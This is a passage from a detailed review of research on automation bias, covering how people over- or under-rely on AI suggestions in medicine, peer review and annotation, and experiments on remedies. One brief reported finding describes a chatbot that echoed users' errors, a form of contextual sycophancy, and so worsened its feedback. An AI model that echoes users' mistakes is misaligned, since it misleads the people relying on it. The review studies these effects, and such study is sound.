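The newer technology has a much better record. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to AI-supported reading or the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

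Finding more cancers at screening could be misleading if many of them would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted cancers found between screening rounds, which include those that readers had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes a serious increase in missed cancers unlikely. AI-supported reading identified 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and the share of healthy women who had false alarms was no higher.

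The simulated AI in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment was wrong for 30% of the mammograms, which helps explain the contrast with the Swedish trial. Radiologists in the Swedish trial may still have missed some cancers because the AI gave those mammograms a low score. The trial compared two complete ways of reading mammograms, so it can show that the gains outweighed these losses, but not how many cancers were missed this way.

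Randomised trials have also found benefits from using AI in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible growths on the screen as the doctor looks. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Sánchez reports that AI raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial of 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% in one of 1,058. Neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed cancer.

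### When doctors work without the AI again

Doctors who get used to AI may perform worse when it is switched off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues tested this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), using records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres then randomly assigned examinations, by date, to be done with or without it. Nineteen doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the following three months.

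*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table gives the percentage of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma (Poland) or at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (Norway).

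| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after it was introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

The before-and-after comparisons were not randomised in either country. The only randomised comparison in Poland was between examinations with and without AI in the later period. AI seems to have helped a little in that comparison, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

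In the Polish study, doctors found fewer adenomas with the AI than they had found without it a few months earlier, which is a reason to doubt that lost skill explains the whole decline. A loss of vigilance could also have lowered detection with the AI, but it would have to outweigh the benefit that the randomised trials found. A simpler explanation is a change in patients or working conditions, which could have lowered detection rates both with and without the AI.

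Conditions changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not account for every possible difference, such as how much time doctors spent looking. They also note that detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, which might partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall.

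If the loss of skill is real, the randomised trials may overstate how useful AI is, because a doctor who uses it on some days and not on others may do worse than usual on the days without it. The same problem arises in labelling, since people in Vicente and Matute's experiment who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after it was removed.

The Norwegian result suggests that any loss does not last. The results for experienced doctors are precise enough to make a lasting decline as large as the Polish one unlikely. The figures for inexperienced doctors are less informative, because several did few examinations in the last phase and all were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided detection fell, whereas the Norwegian doctors had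 stopped. Perhaps people search less carefully while they are used to having help and recover once they know it is gone. Neither study tested this directly.

### Peer review and commercial labelling

Peer reviewers, who score papers for journals and conferences, now often use AI on their own initiative. In *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), Latona and colleagues used detection software to identify AI-assisted reviews at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. When an AI-assisted review and an unassisted review of the same paper had different scores, the AI-assisted review had the higher score in 53.4% of pairs.

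Both reviews in a pair were of the same paper, so the quality of the papers can't explain the difference. The difference may still have nothing to do with anchoring. Reviewers who use AI may be more generous to begin with, or know less about the subject and hesitate to give a low score. Some may have chosen a score first and used AI only to write up their reasons. The detector could also tend to mistake bland, polite reviews for AI-assisted ones, and such reviews probably come with higher scores. Comparing the same reviewers with and without AI would rule out some of these explanations, but only random assignment would rule out all of them.

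The difference is modest, at 534 of every 1,000 pairs against 466, but it would be an example of one-way drift if AI caused it.

Very little comparable evidence from commercial labelling or content moderation is public, even though many people in these jobs check a model's output all day. Nearly everything known about how annotators respond to suggestions comes from experiments and research projects. A company could use its own logs to count how often reviewers overrule a model, but to learn how often they should, it would need reference labels that the suggestions had not influenced.

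## Reviews and meta-analyses: when suggestions change decisions

A meta-analysis averages the results of several studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. This helps when individual studies are small, as many studies of suggestions are. It can't correct a weakness that the studies share, and an average over very different tasks may not describe any of them well.

### Two figures from medicine

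Papers on automation bias often cite the findings that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26% and that advice overturns correct judgements in 6 to 11% of cases. Both figures come from a systematic review of 74 studies in Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012). Rosbach and colleagues credit the 26% to a later review, Lyell and Coiera's *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), but Goddard calculated it.

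The 26% figure comes from four of the 74 studies. Hillson (1995), Tsai (2003) and Southern (2009) had clinicians read electrocardiograms, some with a wrong computer interpretation and some with none. Sowan (2006) tested whether nurses noticed medication errors when they worked from computer-generated or handwritten orders. These are the shares of wrong decisions, calculated from Goddard's counts.

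| Study | Without the computer's output | With wrong output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson | 70% | 87% | 1.24 |
| Tsai | 43% | 52% | 1.19 |
| Southern | 26% | 40% | 1.57 |
| Sowan | 40% | 53% | 1.31 |
| All four | 42% | 54% | 1.26 |

The 26% increase is relative to people who judged the same kind of case without the computer's output, and it applies only when that output is wrong. Wrong output added about 12 wrong decisions per 100. The other 42 would have happened anyway because the cases were hard. If people working alone had been wrong only 10% of the time, 12 extra errors per 100 would have more than doubled their risk. A project with easier items therefore can't apply the 26% to its own error rate.

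The range of plausible values, 11 to 44%, may also be misleading, because the calculation treats every decision as independent and Tsai's 360 decisions came from 30 physicians. Goddard introduces the four studies as ones that found lower accuracy with wrong advice. If any comparable study was left out because it found no drop, the average is too high. Sowan compared two kinds of order, which isn't really a test of advice, though leaving that study out would lower the average only to about 25%. Goddard calls the analysis small and indicative, which seems right. Still, all four studies found effects in the same direction, and in Southern's the errors had serious consequences. Of the 56 doctors who saw the wrong interpretation, 17 recommended urgent treatment to reopen the heart's arteries, compared with 5 of the 49 who didn't see it.

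The range of 6 to 11% instead measures how often clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after consulting an aid, and it comes from four other studies. Goddard did not pool these studies because none had a control group to show how often people change a right answer without help. In one of the four, by McKibbon, clinicians chose their own electronic reference sources, so nobody had proposed an answer to them.

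Like the overturn rate that Rosbach and colleagues reported, the percentages are shares of all cases, not only of those the clinician got right at first. In a study by Westbrook, clinicians were right 29% of the time before using the system and 50% after. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases, or about a quarter of those they had got right. They must also have corrected a wrong answer in 28% of cases, or about 40% of those they had got wrong, so the system helped more often than it hurt.

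### People with AI against the better of the two

Most of the studies Goddard reviewed found that aids improved performance overall. A harder test is whether a person with an AI outperforms the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, applied this test to 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

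For each experiment, they took whichever had scored higher on average, the people or the AI, and compared the combination with that. They expressed the difference as Hedges' g, which puts results from different tasks on one scale:

g ≈ (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

If scores on a test typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points. The full formula includes a small correction for experiments with few participants.

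| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| – tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| – tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 |
| – experiments where the people were better | +0.46 |
| – experiments where the AI was better | −0.54 |

On average, the AI helped people, but using whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, would have produced better results. Choosing a label from a list is a decision task, and decision tasks did worse than creative ones. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, so the gain on them could be due to chance, but chance would not easily explain the difference between the two kinds of task.

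Whether the people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. Where the AI was better, people with AI beat people alone by 0.74 but fell short of the AI by 0.54, so they closed roughly 58% of the gap. Someone who accepted the AI's advice in only some disagreements, without knowing when the AI was right, would get a similar result.

One team in the set used the same design for several tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. On identifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. A person who picked at random between their own answer and the AI's would score between the two. For the hotel reviews, following the AI in about 78% of disagreements, chosen at random, would be enough to produce 69%. Random picking could not produce 90% on the birds, so people must have had some idea of when the AI was right, or else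 the disagreement made them look again. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That's plausible, but it is a guess from the pattern, since the experiments did not assign people to be good or bad at a task.

The comparison is slightly biased against the combination. When people and AI perform almost equally well, chance partly determines which one scores higher, and the higher score probably overstates true performance a little. This bias can't easily explain a gap as large as 0.54. An average score also weights all errors equally, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that a reviewer may be worth having to catch rare, very serious errors even if average accuracy falls.

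### What a shortfall says about reliance

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that studies of joint accuracy don't measure overreliance or underreliance directly, so the −0.23 is not a measure of overreliance. Where the AI was more accurate than the person, the shortfall suggests that underreliance reduced accuracy more than overreliance did. A reviewer who can only keep or change the AI's answer, and who ends up less accurate than the AI, must have introduced more errors than they corrected.

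An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how this happens. The AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they got about 64% correct, 11 points lower than if they had always followed the AI. They also accepted wrong advice in 15.3% of all trials, about three fifths of the times the AI was wrong. Like the doctors who diagnosed eardrums, they relied on the AI both too little and too much.

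### Newer evidence on generative AI

Few of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

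The second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most researchers still don't test the AI alone. Removing eight outlying experiments reduces it to 0.20. The estimates from 2024 and 2026 overlap too much to show that the shortfall has grown, though one would expect it to grow as models improve and outperform people on more tasks. The experiments also had to appear in peer-reviewed venues, which takes time, so many of the models tested are probably well behind current ones.

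The gain over people working alone should be interpreted with more caution. In both analyses, gains were larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The 2026 results also combine accuracy with speed and creative quality, and many experiments with generative AI involve help with writing or ideas rather than checking a proposed label.

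Using agents to extract the data seems to have worked reasonably well. A model from another company rechecked 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched the agents' on 90% of abstracts and 83% of full papers, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks were equally small. Errors in a few papers would barely change an average of 1,955 results, but a consistent mistake in how the agents chose studies could change it more.

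In medicine, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians working with an LLM did not always outperform the LLM alone. Three studies that measured time showed no overall saving. Documentation quality improved, but factual error rates were still around 26 to 36%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain. None of these averages separates out the cases where the LLM's suggestion was wrong. Sánchez raises the concern that fluent, assured language makes people more likely to accept wrong advice, but found no study that tested this directly.

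### Avoiding algorithms and preferring them

If people lose accuracy by overruling good advice, one reason may be that they tend to turn against even a superior algorithm after seeing it err. Dietvorst and colleagues named this tendency algorithm aversion in 2015. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), people may have expected too much accuracy at first, and may doubt that an algorithm can learn from its mistakes.

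In 2019, Logg and colleagues described the opposite, algorithm appreciation. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises the finding that people are more likely to follow identical advice when it comes from an algorithm than from a person, though experts are more averse to algorithmic advice.

Later experiments have had mixed results. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which participants saw numerical predictions about teachers from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the human expert in any of the three, and in the third, with civil servants, they followed it less.

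*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tried to explain why people sometimes prefer AI and sometimes prefer humans, using 442 results from 163 studies. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual (d = 0.27, on much the same scale as g). Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50). MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients who prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI for identifying skin cancer because they want someone to understand their circumstances.

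Half of this explanation is close to common sense, since people tend to prefer a source they think is better. The part about personal treatment adds more, but it mostly concerns people affected by a decision, and an annotator sorting a stranger's comments has less reason to care about it. The same limit applies to a meta-analysis of consumers by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), who found mild aversion on average (d = −0.21) across 440 results and argue that it is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

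Timing probably explains why some of the findings disagree. A person can start out expecting too much of an algorithm and turn against it after an obvious mistake. But only mistakes that people notice can reduce their trust. A reviewer might distrust a model because it mislabelled an easy comment and still accept its errors on subtle ones, which would produce both underreliance and overreliance in the same person.

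The two literatures also make different comparisons. Studies of appreciation compare the weight people give an algorithm's advice with the weight they give a person's, while overreliance depends on how much weight the advice deserves. A reviewer who gives a colleague's estimate a weight of 0.3 and a model's identical estimate a weight of 0.5 shows algorithm appreciation. If the model deserves a weight of 0.8, the reviewer is still underusing it, and if it deserves 0.2, the reviewer is relying on it too much. Whether people prefer algorithms to other people therefore doesn't establish whether they overrely on them. The Greek teachers, for example, rated an algorithm below a colleague but left more of its harsh error in place.

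### Which conditions matter

Lyell and Coiera reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, to see when automation bias occurs. They found it not only in people juggling several tasks, as pilots do, but also in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis that was complicated to verify. Engineers and psychologists who study control rooms had mostly attributed the bias to multitasking. Lyell and Coiera suggest that mental load is the common factor. However, few of the 40 studies had tested the bias statistically against a control condition. In an experiment the two ran with other colleagues, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), neither more complex tasks nor interruptions made any difference to the bias.

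Goddard also cites a study in which harder trials improved performance, apparently because people inspected the data more closely. How an error looks may matter more than task difficulty. In a study of computer-aided detection, the software's false marks were unlike the mistakes people make, so readers could easily dismiss them.

Eight papers in Goddard's review linked experience to overreliance. Inexperienced people were generally more prone to it, though they also gained the most from the aids. But experience with a particular aid can increase overreliance, as one study found that people monitored a familiar system less carefully. Physicians were also more likely to accept an aid's advice when they were unsure of their own diagnosis.

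The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. Goddard cites a study in which doctors were more likely to follow wrong advice when the screen displayed it prominently. Neither review pooled results on the effects of how subjective a task is or how much work it takes to correct a suggestion, so the table relies on single experiments for those conditions.

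| Condition | Direction of the effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the aid | A better aid improves people's accuracy, but they may catch a smaller share of its remaining errors | Consistent on the benefit, mixed on vigilance |
| Difficulty of checking | People accept more wrong suggestions when checking is hard | Mixed: the review by Lyell and Coiera supports it, but their prescribing experiment found no effect of complexity |
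| Subjectivity | People probably move further towards the suggestion when several answers are defensible | Thin: large shifts on interpretive tasks, but no direct comparison with factual ones |
| Expertise | Experts accept fewer wrong suggestions, and may also ignore more right ones | Mixed: protection is strong in some medical studies and absent in others |
| Time pressure | Hurried people often give the aid more weight, which may be justified | Mixed |
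| Prominence of the suggestion | People follow a more prominent suggestion more often | Thin: few studies, and pre-highlighting in New York changed unanimity more than majorities |
| Effort of correcting | People accept more wrong suggestions and reject fewer right ones | Thin: mainly one large experiment |
| Attitude to AI | People who trust AI more accept more of its errors | Fairly consistent, but largely from correlations |

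## Experiments on ways to reduce overreliance

People accept more wrong suggestions when checking them is hard, or when they see an answer before thinking about the item themselves. Most remedies therefore change the order of the work, slow it down or change what appears on the screen. Since any of these changes could also make people reject correct suggestions, a fair test has to include both correct and wrong ones.

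### Judging first

People who must give their own judgement before seeing the model's output have to examine the evidence themselves. A wrong suggestion then appears as a disagreement with their judgement, which gives them a reason to look again. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with descriptions of crimes, in a task modelled on RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials confirm or modify its estimates, and reportedly disagree with them only 3.2% of the time.

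In the first experiment, 150 Spanish participants read three cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half of the participants gave their own judgement (high, medium or low), then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or modified it. The others confirmed or modified the AI's rating first, then gave their own judgement with the rating hidden. These are the percentages who were right about the third case.

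| Group | Own judgement | Confirming or modifying the AI's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Judged first | 66% | 43% |
| Saw the AI's assessment first | 37% | 34% |

People judged much more accurately before they saw the wrong assessment. Once they saw it, their accuracy fell by 23 points, and the remaining difference between the groups could be due to chance.

Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI. Another 32 gave the right answer, so the remaining 32 must have settled on "medium". That compromise is understandable, since the AI had just been right twice. Judging first makes people notice that their answer conflicts with the AI's, but it doesn't help them work out which one is wrong.

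The second experiment had 260 participants and nine easier cases, three of them with wrong assessments. People now gave their own judgement on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for people who had already seen the assessment. When the statements pointed to guilt but the AI suggested innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. The wrong assessments shifted judgements by about ten points even though they were no longer on the screen. When people then confirmed or modified the AI's assessments, only 31% of those who judged first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 30% of the others. Some of these errors may come from the form, because a person who had put the probability of guilt at 25 could reasonably have chosen "medium".

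Other results on answering before seeing the model's output are mixed. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted how defendants would behave before trial. Those who predicted both before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate were the most accurate. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where the model was good, clinicians who answered first did worse on part of the task. If answering first makes people keep their own view, it will help when the model is poor and hurt when it is good.

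When annotators label a passage before seeing the model's label, their first judgement is most useful if the project keeps it alongside any revision. These first labels are close to an unaided baseline, though they can drift towards the model's, as first answers did in Glickman and Sharot's experiments. The method also loses most of the time that suggestions might save, since everyone labels from scratch.

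The project should also hide the person's first judgement from the model. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found that people's errors carried over into a chatbot's responses, which made its feedback worse and lowered people's final performance. Teaching people about AI and how to prompt it reduced the chatbot's direct copying of their wrong rankings but did not stop their errors from affecting its responses.

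### Delays and advice on request

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) starts from the idea that people rarely examine each AI suggestion and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which they apply to every case. A cognitive forcing function interrupts this habit at the moment of decision, for example by making people wait.

In their experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a note of its confidence when it was unsure. In the three forcing designs, workers had to click a button to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table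 shows how often workers picked the right ingredient to remove.

| Design | When the AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 57% |

With the forcing designs, workers followed 48% of the AI's wrong suggestions, down from 64%. Workers with no AI still did much better on the questions where the AI was wrong, so the designs removed less than half of the harm.

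Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, workers chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 67% with a forcing design. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy with a more accurate model. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, gaining 19 points on wrong suggestions would add about one correct answer per 100, but losing five points on right ones would lose almost five.

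Buçinca and colleagues found no detectable difference between the three forcing designs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a wait works better than answering first. They also used a questionnaire to measure participants' "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers that gave both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among high scorers, and from 3% to 6% among low scorers. Only the high scorers' gain was statistically clear. Both groups improved by similar amounts (21 and 17 points) on the simpler task of finding the ingredient to remove, so the evidence that forcing mainly helps people who like thinking is modest.

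The paper reports a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. Workers found the forcing designs more complex. They also rated them slightly lower for trust and preference, but those differences could be due to chance. The pattern was clearer across individuals, as people who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. A project that chooses the interface its annotators prefer could therefore let more errors through.

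Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations. Paying people to think harder has also had limited success. The bonus in the emissions experiment made no difference. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which payment raised people's accuracy with a usually wrong AI from 9% to 16%, still below the 27% they achieved without the AI.

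### Warnings and lessons

Warning reviewers about anchoring takes little effort, so it would be an ideal remedy if it worked. To test a warning, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) adapted the earlier experiment on policy experts in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*. Six analysts assigned 13 topics to passages from school improvement plans in Missouri. They worked on some plans alone, on others with an LLM's suggestions, and on the rest with suggestions and an instruction to be sceptical because the suggestions might anchor them.

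| Measure | Alone | With suggestions | With suggestions and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the LLM | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Agreement between analysts, beyond chance | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words read per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

Suggestions raised agreement with the LLM by 19 points, and the warning reduced that increase by only two. With six participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the warning. Everyone completed the conditions in the same order, with the warning last, so practice may explain why they were fastest in that condition. Without blind judges, we can't tell how much of the extra agreement was error.

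The results from an earlier stage of the study are no more encouraging. The LLM had proposed eight topics, and three pairs of analysts drew up their own lists. The unaided pair listed 15 topics, four of which matched the LLM's. The pair given the LLM's list had eight, three of which matched, and the pair given both the list and the warning had 11, seven of which matched. Discussion may have helped more, because the final list agreed on by all six analysts included five topics that the LLM had not proposed. But the unaided pair joined that discussion and may have supplied those five.

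Telling the New York annotators that the suggestions they saw came from AI, an even milder warning, made little difference.

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested whether teaching students about ChatGPT would make them rely less on its wrong answers. Nineteen Estonian school students read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, while another 17 read only a general introduction. All 36 then worked on eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong.

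Students who read the longer text accepted 49% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rejected 37% of its right answers, compared with 19%, a difference less likely to be chance. Averaged across the puzzles ChatGPT got right and those it got wrong, they made the right choice about whether to use its answer about 57% of the time, compared with 62% for the other group. The text seems to have made students more suspicious without helping them tell wrong answers from right ones.

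One possible reason is that a student who can't solve a puzzle has trouble recognising a wrong solution and is unlikely to produce a better one. In the puzzle-by-puzzle results, students in the two groups rejected wrong answers 69 times but then found the right answer only 22 times. Annotators who don't understand the categories may likewise reject a wrong label without finding the right one.

The sample is far too small to show that lessons never work. Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments in which short texts reduced overreliance. One text warned that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data, and people can apply a specific warning like this more easily than general advice to be careful.

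Practice may also help more than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop at a French school, where pupils aged 13 to 15 practised judging and improving an LLM's answers. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not attended used an LLM on six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

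Pupils who attended the workshop used 52% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67% for the others, but nearly as many of the good ones (74% and 79%). After using an incomplete prompt, they asked follow-up questions 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They also judged the LLM's responses more accurately and scored modestly higher on the problems. This looks like the selective caution that the Estonian text did not produce. However, classes attended based on the school's timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. Nobody has shown that the effect lasts beyond two days.

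### Explanations and confidence figures

An explanation should help people notice when the AI's reasoning is bad. But it is also an argument for the AI's suggestion, and a convincing one may make people more likely to accept a wrong answer than if they saw the answer alone.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested the effect of explanations in studies with 1,626 online workers. The workers judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance exam. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. Everyone with an AI saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases in a review or a short written argument.

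On the beer reviews, workers alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Workers who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the exam questions, they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, they helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes there.

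Better explanations did not solve the problem, as phrases picked by a person worked no better than phrases picked by a program. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing arguments for two answers whenever the AI was unsure. This made people follow the AI less, but doubting a recommendation only helps someone who can then work out the right answer, and people's final accuracy did not rise.

*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. In annotation, highlighting the sentence that supports a label could make a wrong label easy to reject, while a paragraph on why a speaker seems mistrustful only gives the reviewer more to read. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that when the AI was wrong about tutoring decisions, people who saw its suggestions made more errors than those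 who worked without them. This was true whether the AI showed only a label, highlighted text or gave its reasoning.

Choosing which explanations to show may work better. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had people predict incomes and reoffending with a model's help. GPT-4 wrote a comment on how each fact about a person might support the model's prediction. Showing all the comments at once, or one after another, made no significant difference to accuracy. The researchers then built a program that chose which comments to show, using data on how earlier participants had reacted. This raised accuracy and reduced overreliance compared with the other ways of showing them. To use this method, a labelling project would first have to collect many decisions on items with known answers.

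There is little evidence that showing confidence figures reduces overreliance. Bansal and colleagues showed them to every participant who had an AI, so their experiment can't isolate the figures' effect. In the meal experiment, noting when the AI was unsure did no better than an explanation alone.

### Evidence without a verdict

A display can also give people the information they need to make a decision without recommending one. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations raised people's trust in both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources helped them accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

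In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had online raters fact-check sentences written by Gemini, Google's model. An AI assistant broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. One group of raters worked without the assistant, and nine other groups saw different parts of its output. The groups averaged about 72 people. The main comparison covered the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident and less accurate than people.

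Raters who saw only the search results and selected quotations correctly judged 79% of the sentences the AI had got right, compared with 71% for unaided raters. On the sentences the AI had got wrong, they were correct 64% of the time, compared with 62% for unaided raters. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. This overreliance occurred even though all the raters had read warnings that the information could be misleading.

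There is good reason to expect quotations to help, because a quotation can be useful even when the AI has misread it. They were the only one of the nine displays to raise accuracy overall, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.023 suggests. If none of the displays had any effect, there would be roughly a one in five chance that at least one would differ from the baseline by that much.

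When Jain and colleagues repeated the comparison with more experienced raters from the same pool, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate. The researchers conclude that experienced raters need a different kind of help. That may be right, since unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75% to 83%, but the quotations' earlier benefit could also have been partly luck.

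The project also limited overreliance by not asking people about every sentence. It accepted the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and used a majority vote of unaided raters for the rest. This method was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for people alone. It depends on the AI being unsure when it is likely to be wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested 260 versions of this routing on a wider set of tasks, such as spotting unsafe plans and dishonest answers. On average, they scored 0.3 points lower than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

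### Conflicting answers and later disclosure

Two annotation projects from 2026 build a remedy for overreliance into their workflow. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators judge first. A senior expert then checks random items and selected disagreements between annotators and the model, and keeps the annotator's label unless there is clear evidence against it. This rule limits the model's influence on the final labels. But GPT-4o had also helped find the patterns behind the annotation guidelines, so it may have influenced the annotators through them.

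Yi has people decide between two models' conflicting answers. On one page of a medical directory, the full process left about three errors per 1,000 words, measured against transcriptions that two people had made without a model. This shows that the workflow can produce accurate data, but Yi did not compare reviewers who saw two answers with reviewers who saw one. *WhoSaidIt* also has no group of annotators who saw the model's output first, so neither project tests whether its remedy reduces anchoring.

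Related experiments give Yi's idea limited support. Jain and colleagues showed one group of raters two AI arguments for opposite verdicts. These raters did not overrely on the AI, but they did no better than unaided raters when the AI was right, so they may have ignored the arguments.

Shi and colleagues gave raters up to three answers from one model, in random order and with its confidence hidden. On questions the model got wrong, the majority answer of three raters was right 21% of the time, compared with 37% without help. On one set of questions, when the model's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. The comparison was not randomised, and on some tasks the assistant lacked the web search that the model had used when tested alone. Still, answers from one model are not independent opinions, and using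 different models, as Yi did, should help only where the models disagree.

### Ranking the remedies

This ranking reflects the strength of the evidence that each remedy reduces errors from wrong suggestions, not the size of the benefit.

1. **Collecting and keeping a first judgement.** Two randomised experiments show that people judge better before they see a wrong suggestion. The benefit largely disappears if the project keeps only the revised answer.
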